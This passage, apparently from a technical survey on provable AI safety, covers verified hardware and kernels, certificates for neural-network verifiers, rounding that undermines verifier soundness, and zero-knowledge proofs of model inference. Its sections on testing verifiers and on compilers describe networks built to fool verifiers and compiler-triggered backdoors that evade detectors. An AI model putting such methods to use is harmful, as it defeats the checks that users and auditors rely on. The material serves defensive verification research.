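Correct outputs can also leak secrets through their timing. A server that takes slightly longer to reject a nearly correct password helps an attacker guess it. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) extended Bedrock2 and its compiler proof to rule out such leaks, but left the matching processor proofs for later. Other researchers at MIT have verified hardware security modules, small devices that hold cryptographic keys, down to what happens on their wires in each clock cycle.

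### From the design to the object

To build the light switch, the group translated the Kami design into a language called Bluespec, then into Verilog, and then into a configuration for the FPGA. The theorem covers none of these translations, although the bitstream methods described earlier could check the last one. It also leaves out the Ethernet card and whatever turns a write to a special address into a voltage on a wire.

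The proof holds only if the FPGA itself works. If its clock runs too fast, signals don't settle before the next tick, and the processor can do things that its design rules out. A relay whose contacts have welded together will keep the light on even after a correct command to switch it off. The trusted base also includes Coq's kernel, the computer that runs it, and the definition of an acceptable trace.

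These two devices are laboratory demonstrations, and their theorems would remain true if somebody loaded a different circuit or program onto the same board. They therefore don't refute the claim, made by sceptics of provable safety, that no physically deployed system has a guarantee of this kind. They do show that proofs can cover more than isolated pieces of software. In the light switch, one proof extends from the application to the processor's pipeline. It leaves out a few translation tools, an FPGA and some ordinary peripherals. Engineers can test all of these, but tests can't give the certainty of a proof, and the physical parts have to be tested on every unit.

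### What AI-written proofs have changed

Erbsen calls the work behind his thesis a "several-year, several-person" exploration, and that much effort used to be normal. According to the blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, and the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

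AI has greatly reduced the time such proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The two researchers didn't need to read the proof, because Rocq (formerly Coq) checks every step. But they had to design the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

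Their theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds even when eight processor cores are running at once and the power can fail at any moment. Like the light switch's theorem, it doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything.

The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk image, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, and a hash of the two files is enough to identify what the proof covers. *SafeJIT* (2026), a verified JavaScript engine, uses a separate program to compare the bytes in the proof with those in the executable file, one by one.

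Both projects assume that the processor behaves like Sail, RISC-V's official formal model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in that model, and also found eleven bugs in the kernel. Any proof that ends at an instruction set is vulnerable to errors like the one in Sail, because a proof based on a faulty model may not apply to any real processor.

Verifying processors against the same model would help. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announced that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had created a framework to do this for CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor core designed by Microsoft. The proofs cover runs of any length. Joining such a result to a software proof would still require both to use the same version of the model and the same processor features, and someone would have to connect the proofs, which may come from different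 tools.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a more ambitious attempt. Working alone with AI agents for five weeks, Hickey produced a verified compiler, an application and a chip containing a RISC-V processor, and sent the design to a shared manufacturing run for small chips. Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq, checked the mathematical proofs. For the later steps, SAT-based equivalence checks compared successive versions of the circuit, because no public tool could translate general Verilog into Lean.

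Much less of this chip is proved than the title suggests. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the cells that store single bits, came from designs checked in Lean. Those 288 belong to arithmetic units and the circuits that feed data in and out. AI agents wrote the rest, including the processor core, directly in a hardware language. The MIT light switch has a stronger proof of its processor. Hickey's preprint is the only account of the project, and its evidence goes no further than a layout file.

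*Rtl2lean* (2026) addresses the missing translation by converting hardware designs into Lean. An AI system then proposes intermediate results, and Lean checks them. On six designs it produced 403 theorems, all proved. This is encouraging, but the theorems are about the translated designs, so if the translation contains an error, they might not hold for the original hardware.

### The distance to an AI accelerator

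Hickey's final layout contains 11,212 logic cells, which is fewer than 350,000 transistors even at 30 per cell. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors, more than 200,000 times as many. This ratio somewhat overstates the difficulty, because an accelerator contains thousands of copies of the same arithmetic units, and one proof can cover all the copies. The parts that move data between these units, schedule work and share memory are harder to verify, because a proof has to consider many events happening in different orders. This was also one of the main difficulties with the eight-core kernel.

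The lack of open formal descriptions may be the bigger obstacle. Proving that software runs correctly on an accelerator requires a formal description of what the accelerator's commands do. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) presents a method for checking whether the commands a compiler issues carry out the intended operation, such as one layer of a neural network. Its researchers knew of only one framework, 3LA, that offers open formal descriptions of machine-learning accelerators. They tested their method on two of these accelerators, one for speech recognition and one for the convolutional layers common in image processing. Both are research-scale designs, and the method does not check whether the circuits match their descriptions.

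Nvidia has published the complete design of one accelerator, NVDLA, intended for small devices. Hasan, Hasan and Alam (2026) used it as the case study in their survey, *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, and cautioned that AI-generated security analyses still need support from simulation and formal reasoning. Nvidia's data-centre chips are proprietary. The company could verify one internally with the same techniques and publish the theorem, but a buyer without the design couldn't rerun the proof checker or tell what the theorem was about.

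## Verified neural networks that behave differently once deployed

Most programs that verify neural networks treat the network as a mathematical function and don't model the chip it runs on. They prove that the function has some property, usually robustness, for a whole range of inputs. For example, if a network labels an image of a handwritten digit as a 7, the verifier has to prove that the label stays 7 as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than a tenth of the full scale. The image has 784 pixels, so nobody could test every combination of changes.

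The verifier can instead use the box method to calculate the lowest and highest score each digit could receive. If the lowest score for 7 is above the highest score for every other digit, the property holds. If not, it may still hold, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. The verifier can narrow them by dividing the problem into cases. It often divides at a ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit then follows a linear formula in each case.

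### Certificates for neural networks

Verifiers are complicated programs that may have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that second place went to vibecheck, a tool its developers built with an AI coding agent in two months. Verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can write out a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

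If the property is false, the evidence is an input that violates it, and anyone can check it by running the network. Showing that no such input exists is harder. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains how the verifier Marabou does it. In the paper's small example, a network's output is *y* = *f*₂ + 2*f*₃, where *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the outputs of two ReLUs. The claim is that *y* is always greater than −1. Marabou assumes that *y* is −1 or less and looks for a contradiction. It writes the last layer as *f*₂ + 2*f*₃ − *y* = 0. Neither ReLU output can be negative, and −*y* is at least 1 by assumption, so the left side is at least 1 and can't equal 0. The certificate only has to record what to multiply each equation by before adding them together, which here is 1 for this equation and 0 for all the others. Farkas's lemma guarantees that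 such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

In larger networks, the contradiction often appears only after Marabou has split some ReLUs into their two cases. The certificate is then a tree with a split at each fork and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and redoes the arithmetic for each branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of units.

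Marabou has its own proof checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes an independent checker, written in a language that lets its developers prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates that use exact fractions, so the checker never has to round.

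This works only for small networks. Isac and colleagues tested the certificate-producing version of Marabou on every competition benchmark where it scales reasonably. Their largest network, a digit reader with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, has about 575,000 parameters. Another benchmark consists of collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Marabou originally ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 verification problems for these networks. After Isac and colleagues changed it to discard steps that the final proof didn't need, it solved 151 and timed out after five hours on the other 29.

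Checking can also be slow. For the digit reader, an average certificate originally took 1,633 seconds to check, longer than the 1,278 seconds it took to find. A more thorough pruning method reduced the checking time to 266 seconds. Checking was much faster for multipliers in proof-carrying hardware, taking a fraction of a second even when the search had taken most of a day.

Verifiers that don't produce certificates can attempt larger networks. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same range for the year before. The organisers set problems for networks of these sizes, but the verifiers did not necessarily solve them. The problems for the largest network begin with changes to a single pixel. One benchmark uses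 transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but its designers reduced them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

### How the order of addition can change an output

All of these proofs can be correct and still fail to describe the network that a machine runs, because chips round numbers. A 32-bit single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so around 100,000,000 the format can represent only every eighth whole number, and 100,000,001 gets rounded to 100,000,000. A machine that computes (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

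Suppose a unit *u* in the infusion pump's network receives this sum, and the pump's hourly rate is 42 − 40*u* millilitres. In exact arithmetic, *u* is 1 and the rate is 2. A pump that adds from left to right in single precision gets *u* = 0 and delivers 42, even though its weights and their hash match those in the proof.

Some verifiers do allow for rounding. They calculate a lower and an upper bound for each sum, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If such a verifier adds from left to right in single precision, it finds that 100,000,000 + 1 lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so *u* lies between 0 and 8, a range that includes the dangerous 0. But if the verifier subtracts first, both bounds are exactly 1 and it certifies the pump as safe. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it gets 1 in either order. Bounds of exactly 1 are correct for the exact sum but don't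 cover what the pump computes.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce. They prove that common verification methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. If a machine always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order and rounds outward will be practically sound. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result.

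Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways, and a unit in a real network may add thousands. Szász and colleagues found that adding the numbers in order of size doesn't always give the lowest result. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard in general.

### What changes from one machine to another

A network's designers rarely choose the order of addition. A graphics chip splits a long sum among many processing units, and the split depends on the chip, the library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. The library supplies kernels, which are small programs for operations such as multiplying two matrices, and different kernels may add in different orders. *TAO* (2025) notes that the scheduling of work on a chip can also make results vary. The same machine may then give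 slightly different results for the same input on two runs.

A company might also change the number format, developing a network in single precision and then running it with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. This conversion, called quantization, moves each weight to the nearest value available in the smaller format. If the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. For an input of 2, the product rises from 0.52 to 0.6, which could take it past a threshold of 0.55. If the company converts the file before publishing its hash, the hash at least identifies the converted weights. But software can also convert the weights as it loads them, which leaves the file and its hash unchanged.

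Before a network runs, a compiler often rewrites its operations to suit the hardware. It may merge several operations into one or compute an image filter with a faster algorithm. The original and rewritten versions are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs. It adds that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough about the implementation to determine how results will be rounded. These discrepancies occur even when the hardware works as designed.

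### Testing the verifiers

Researchers had already exploited numerical errors in verification. Jia and Rinard presented one attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), but according to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the optimisation program that some verifiers rely on. A verifier with a more careful optimiser, or none, could avoid that problem. Szász and colleagues went further by building networks that mislead a verifier even when its own calculation is correct.

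The researchers began with a digit reader that had two image-processing layers and a layer of 100 units, trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. They then made five altered versions, each with a few extra units that responded to the computing environment, regardless of the image, and could shift every label to the next digit. Two versions responded to numerical precision and three to the order of addition. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the shift was inactive and 0.11% when it was active.

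The networks that responded to precision behaved as intended. Szász and colleagues tested the other three in eight environments on the same desktop computer, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. With one library on the CPU, the first network worked normally on single images but failed on batches of ten. With the other library on the GPU, the results were reversed. The second network failed in only one environment, and the third worked normally in all eight.

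They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the altered networks to check robustness for the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should not have confirmed robustness for any of these images.

| Verifier | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed |
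| β-CROWN (three configurations) | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

"Missed" usually meant that the verifier confirmed between 94 and 97 of the 100 images, about as many as for the unaltered network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught the easy case because their calculations happened to activate the shift. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder case to luck, because their proofs show that these methods can't guarantee success. β-CROWN belongs to the toolkit that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, and the version the researchers tested ignored rounding errors completely.

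How much this matters in practice depends on who made the network. The extra units contain very large weights, which Szász and colleagues call "quite obvious to detect", although they think an attacker could disguise them. The hardest case did not misbehave in any environment they tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. It is fair to demand this of a proof, but the case is weak evidence that a network from an honest supplier would be dangerous.

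In an honestly made network, the differences are usually tiny and affect only inputs near a boundary between two labels. Such inputs still cause trouble. The competition's organisers used to accept a claimed counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on a CPU with fixed software versions and checked it without tolerance. Counterexamples that violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed still earned full points, but they no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that although this makes borderline results reproducible, it does not give a verdict that holds for every implementation.

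### Compilers and services that change a model

An attacker can also use the compiler. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler translates them. Before compilation, a certain input pattern had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. Afterwards, the pattern changed the model's answer every time. The two versions always gave the same prediction on ordinary inputs, so comparing them on a normal test set wouldn't have revealed the difference. The attack worked with different combinations of compilers and hardware.

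Compilers can damage a model's output even without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and tries to provide the same quality on all of them.

One of the faults arose when Claude chose its next token, the word or word fragment it adds to a reply. The model calculated the probability of each candidate in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4010 round to the same number in bf16, but in 32 bits the second is higher. As a result, operations sometimes disagreed about which token was most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from the candidates.

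In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed a workaround they had added in December 2024. The workaround had been hiding another bug in the compiler. This bug sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The engineers switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

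The other two faults had simpler causes. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline, and the company investigated because users complained.

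Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure, and a hash of the model's weights could have been correct despite them. No certificate covered these models, and the faults made answers worse rather than violating a proven safety property. But a proof about the weights alone would not have ruled out any of the three.

### What a certificate would have to specify

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that one would have to make strong assumptions about where the network runs, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. The easiest case is a deterministic machine, which performs the same operations in the same order every time. The verifier could follow that order and use the machine's precision and rounding rules. The researchers also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of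 a fixed step and makes quantization error easier to bound.

Covering every order may be more feasible than their conjecture about NP-hardness suggests, because a verifier doesn't need the exact extreme. A textbook bound limits the error from adding *n* numbers in any order to about (*n* − 1) × *r* times the sum of their absolute values, where *r* is the largest relative error from a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in single precision. For the pump's sum, the limit is about 24, so a verifier that used it would not certify the pump. For 1,000 ordinary terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.006, which a network with a comfortable margin could tolerate.

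These allowances accumulate from layer to layer, and they become useless if the chip adds long sums in a 16-bit format. They also don't cover a compiler that replaces the sum with a different calculation. The software-level approach avoids this last problem by verifying the network as a program, usually in C, with every operation written out. As with the light switch, a separate proof would still have to connect that program to the machine code.

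*TAO* reports that making systems deterministic, so that they give identical results across GPUs, slows them down and takes considerable engineering work. Its own protocol instead accepts small differences when one machine checks another's computation, with a separate tolerance for each type of operation. If a difference is too large, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to recheck. This makes it possible to check a result on another manufacturer's chip. But it doesn't establish that the verified property still holds despite the differences the protocol allows, and in a network like the pump's, one unit turns a small numerical difference into a dangerous dose.

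A certificate for a deployed network therefore has to specify more than the weights. It must also specify the type of hardware, the compiler with its version and settings, the exact kernels that carry out the operations, and the number format of every operation, including the intermediate sums. If the batch size can affect the order of addition, the certificate has to fix it or cover every size in use. For a chatbot, it must also specify the code that selects tokens. A company that runs one model on three kinds of chip would need one proof that covers all three or a separate proof for each, and a routine compiler update could make any of these proofs out of date.

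Many of the items on this list are files, so a certificate could include hashes of the compiled program and its kernels as well as the weights. Those hashes wouldn't cover the type of chip or an order of addition that the chip's scheduler sets while the network is running, because neither is a file.

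## Zero-knowledge proofs that an output came from a committed model

A company could prove that each reply *y* equals *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the calculation the model performs, *W* its weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed for choosing tokens. The company could then avoid specifying its chips, compilers and kernels, because a user who can check the proof doesn't need to know which machine did the work. A defective chip or a dishonest operator can prevent a valid proof, but has almost no chance of producing one for a wrong reply.

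The claim makes sense only if *F* has a single correct result. Such systems therefore replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The infusion pump's sum would then be 1 on every chip.

The company works in four steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to the weights, once for each model release.
2. It rewrites the model as arithmetic over a finite field, a number system with a limited supply of whole numbers.
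3. For each answer, it computes a proof that every step of this arithmetic is right.
4. The user's checking program tests the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

The user also has to compare the commitment with the one published for the advertised model, which is the first check in the *NanoZK* (2026) protocol. Otherwise the company could commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that every answer came from it. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so the company can keep its weights secret.

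### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices. Suppose the company multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and claims the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The user could redo the multiplication, but that takes about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* matrices.

Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, needs far less computation. The user picks a random vector *r*, here (1, 2), multiplies B by it to get (17, 23), and then multiplies A by that result to get (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed product C by *r* also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last result would have been (63, 145). The test takes about 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 5,120 is 79 million instead of 134 billion.

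A wrong product can pass the check by chance. If the claimed product is wrong, its difference from the true product has at least one row with a nonzero entry. The claim passes only if that row multiplied by *r* gives 0. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, only one of the *p* possible values for the entry that multiplies the nonzero one gives this result. Over a field of size *p*, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*. The user must choose *r* after the company has fixed its claim, because a company that knew *r* was (1, 2) could replace the second row of C with (45, 49), which also gives 143.

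In the simplest finite fields, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, and anything larger wraps around. If *p* is 101, then 143 becomes 42, so a company could pass off 42 as 143. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, uses a *p* of 2,130,706,433 and limits every intermediate number so that no such substitution is possible. The longest sums in the model's linear layers, for example, stay below 2²⁹, or about 537 million. If Sable also drew its random numbers from this field, a forger with a one-in-two-billion chance of success could try billions of times, so it draws them from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

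### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires all three matrices. A user of a closed model doesn't have the weights, and a network produces too many intermediate numbers to send. Sable's record of one 16,384-token sequence contains about 600 billion of them. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value.

To see how, number the rows and columns 0 and 1 and write each matrix as a formula:

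- A(*i*, *k*) = 1 + 2*i* + *k*
- B(*k*, *j*) = 5 + 2*k* + *j*
- C(*i*, *j*) = 19 + 24*i* + 3*j* + 4*ij*

C(1, 1), for example, is 50. The formulas also give values outside the original table. The user picks *i* = 2 and *j* = 3 at random, and the company replies that C(2, 3) = 100. If C is the product of A and B, this must equal A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3), which is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10.

The company saves the user from computing that sum by sending the polynomial *g*(*k*) = A(2, *k*) × B(*k*, 3) = 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*². The user checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random *k*, say 4, and calculates that *g*(4) = 144. The last step is to confirm that A(2, 4) is 9 and B(4, 3) is 16, since 9 × 16 = 144.

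If the company had changed the 50 to 51, C(2, 3) would be 106, and it would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. It might send 43 + 18*k* + 2*k*², but at *k* = 4 this gives 147 instead of 144. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most two points, so checking at a random *k* will expose the fraud with probability at least 1 − 2/*p*.

Larger matrices need more rounds. With 5,120 columns, *k* has 13 binary digits, and the protocol handles one digit per round, so it takes 13 rounds. A false claim passes *n* rounds with polynomials of degree *d* with probability at most *nd* divided by the size of the field. Here the degree is 2, so the bound is 26 in about 2¹²⁴.

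B contains the weights, so the company proves that the committed weights give 16 at the chosen point. A contains the output of the previous layer, so another sum-check reduces the claim about A to one about that layer's input. The process continues backwards until it reaches the prompt, which the user knows.

Sum-checks handle addition and multiplication, but a network also rounds numbers and applies functions such as ReLU. For these steps, the company shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens contains 108 billion such lookups. The proof checks many lookups at once by comparing two sums at a random number *Z*. Each looked-up value *a* adds 1/(*Z* − *a*) to the first sum, and each table entry *v* adds *m*/(*Z* − *v*) to the second, where *m* is the number of times the company claims to have used that entry. A value missing from the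 table makes the sums differ, unless the company looks it up exactly *p* times. Its fractions then add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is 0 because *p* counts as 0 in the field. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, which is fewer than *p*.

The company can derive each random number from a hash of everything in the proof so far, so the user doesn't have to be online to choose it. Because the hash covers the claim being tested, the company has to fix that claim before it learns the number used to test it. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

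### Committing to the weights and hiding them

The commitment has to fix billions of weights while allowing the company to prove a single value computed from them. Sable treats each column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. For example, the weights 3 and 2 give the line 3 + 2*x*, which has the values 3, 5, 7 and 9 at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The company then builds a Merkle tree over the values. Two different lines share at most one point, so changing a weight changes at least three of the four values, and a random sample will probably include a changed value. Each Sable proof reveals the values at 153 random places in every column.

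But this redundancy also leaks the weights. Any two of the four values determine the line, and any half of the values in one of Sable's columns determine all of that column's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal an entire model. Sable is therefore not zero-knowledge, and Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge system hides a model's weights by mixing in random numbers. To hide the single weight 3, for example, a company could choose a random slope *s* and commit to values of 3 + *sx*. The value at *x* = 1 is equally likely to be any number in the field, so it reveals nothing about the weight, but anyone who also saw a second value could work the weight out. This protection fails once users have seen too many values. FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that Anthropic published in 2026, can serve at most 688,127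 batches of requests from one commitment, according to Solberg.

### A 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics card

Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model with 64 layers, using one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and a single CPU core checked it in 18.8 seconds. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents, based on public rental prices. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 397.5 seconds to prove and 40.2 seconds to check. Most of the checking time is overhead from the Python parts of the program, and Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to need only a few seconds. These are the developer's own measurements, but the code and test scripts are public.

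Progress has been quick. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) was the first system in this line of work to handle models with 13 billion parameters. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved inference for the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Solberg compares zkLLM and FlashProve with Sable.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | 32.5 billion |
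| Tokens | 2,048 | 24 × 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Graphics chip | A100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Time per parameter used and token | 30.2 ps | 0.56 ps | 0.69 ps |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement. Proof size has not improved in the same way. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof was 183 kB and took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 MB per request.

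Some older time estimates for these proofs are much too high. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 23 days to commit to the model and another 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. But zkLLM commits to a model only once, which took 986 seconds. The 18 days come from multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000, although 803 seconds was the time for an entire 2,048-token sequence. Once a reply is complete, one pass through the network covers all its tokens.

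Proving a reply still takes far longer than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as its own integer model takes to compute it, and about 90 times as long as standard software takes with the same model in an 8-bit floating-point format. In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

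### What the proof covers

A correct proof can still let a company cheat if the claim it proves is too narrow. A company could cut replies short to save money, since the first half of a correct reply also came from the model. Sable's claim therefore includes the stopping rule. The company could also try many random seeds and keep the reply it liked best, so Sable makes the seed depend on a number that the user chooses. The proof covers the full sequence of tokens, so the user notices any instructions that the company secretly put before the prompt.

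By default, each FlashProve proof checks one token, the most probable one after a window of 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the company has cut short as if it were complete.

The larger limitation is that the proof covers the integer model, not the original. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B to 8-bit weights and replaced functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with lookup tables. The integer model and the original had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

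The proof applies to the answers users receive only if the company serves them this integer model. Solberg wrote software that serves the model and produces exactly the results the proof requires. It generates text for a single user about as fast as the 8-bit floating-point version, and at 79% of that version's speed with 32 sequences at once. It processes prompts more slowly, so replies take longer to start.

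This is a reasonable tradeoff for removing the uncertainty about rounding, but a company can't carry over a certificate or test result from the original model, because a different choice at about one position in seven is enough to make many long replies diverge. The company would have to repeat its safety tests on the integer model.

Song tries to avoid the substitution by committing to the floating-point calculation the server actually performs. The proof checks a random sample of the steps, allowing a small rounding error in each. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6. Song argues that realistic ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far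 more than half of the steps. Song's main test of the latest version used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of a model's layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Joining a safety certificate to the commitment

A certificate and an inference proof can refer to the same commitment. The certificate shows that the committed weights have some property, and the inference proof shows that this answer came from the committed weights. Both concern the same weights because nobody can feasibly find a second set that fits the commitment. If the certificate is about the integer model, both proofs also use the same arithmetic, which removes the mismatch that Szász and colleagues exploited.

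With open weights, anyone can run the proof checker on the certificate. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would have to prove, in zero knowledge, that it has a certificate the checker would accept. This is possible in principle, because checking a certificate is a calculation. But an average certificate for Marabou's digit reader took 266 seconds to check even after pruning, and at Sable's overhead of about 50 times, proving that check would take nearly four hours. The real overhead could well be higher, because the certificate's fractions don't fit easily into a field designed for small whole numbers.

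For a large language model, certifying a test result is more realistic. In an essay calling for verification hardware, the American think tank IFP points out that outsiders can't be sure that a published result came from the model in question, or that the developer hasn't changed the model since. Inference proofs address both concerns. An auditor could send 1,000 test prompts, require a proof for each answer, and sign a statement containing the score and the commitment. At Sable's speed, proving 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens would take one graphics card about 26 hours and cost $64. A user who later received an answer with a proof for the same commitment would know that the audited model had produced it. With a zero-knowledge system, the auditor would never see the weights.

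The score would still be statistical evidence about 1,000 prompts. It wouldn't rule out that the company had trained the model on those prompts, and somebody would have to grade the answers fairly.

IFP's essay calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. That is still fair for proving every answer a popular chatbot gives, but the 2026 results show that it is too pessimistic for audits.

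Researchers are also working on proofs about a committed model's training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each measurement covers a 512-token challenge, while training a large language model involves trillions of tokens.

### Proof-carrying output

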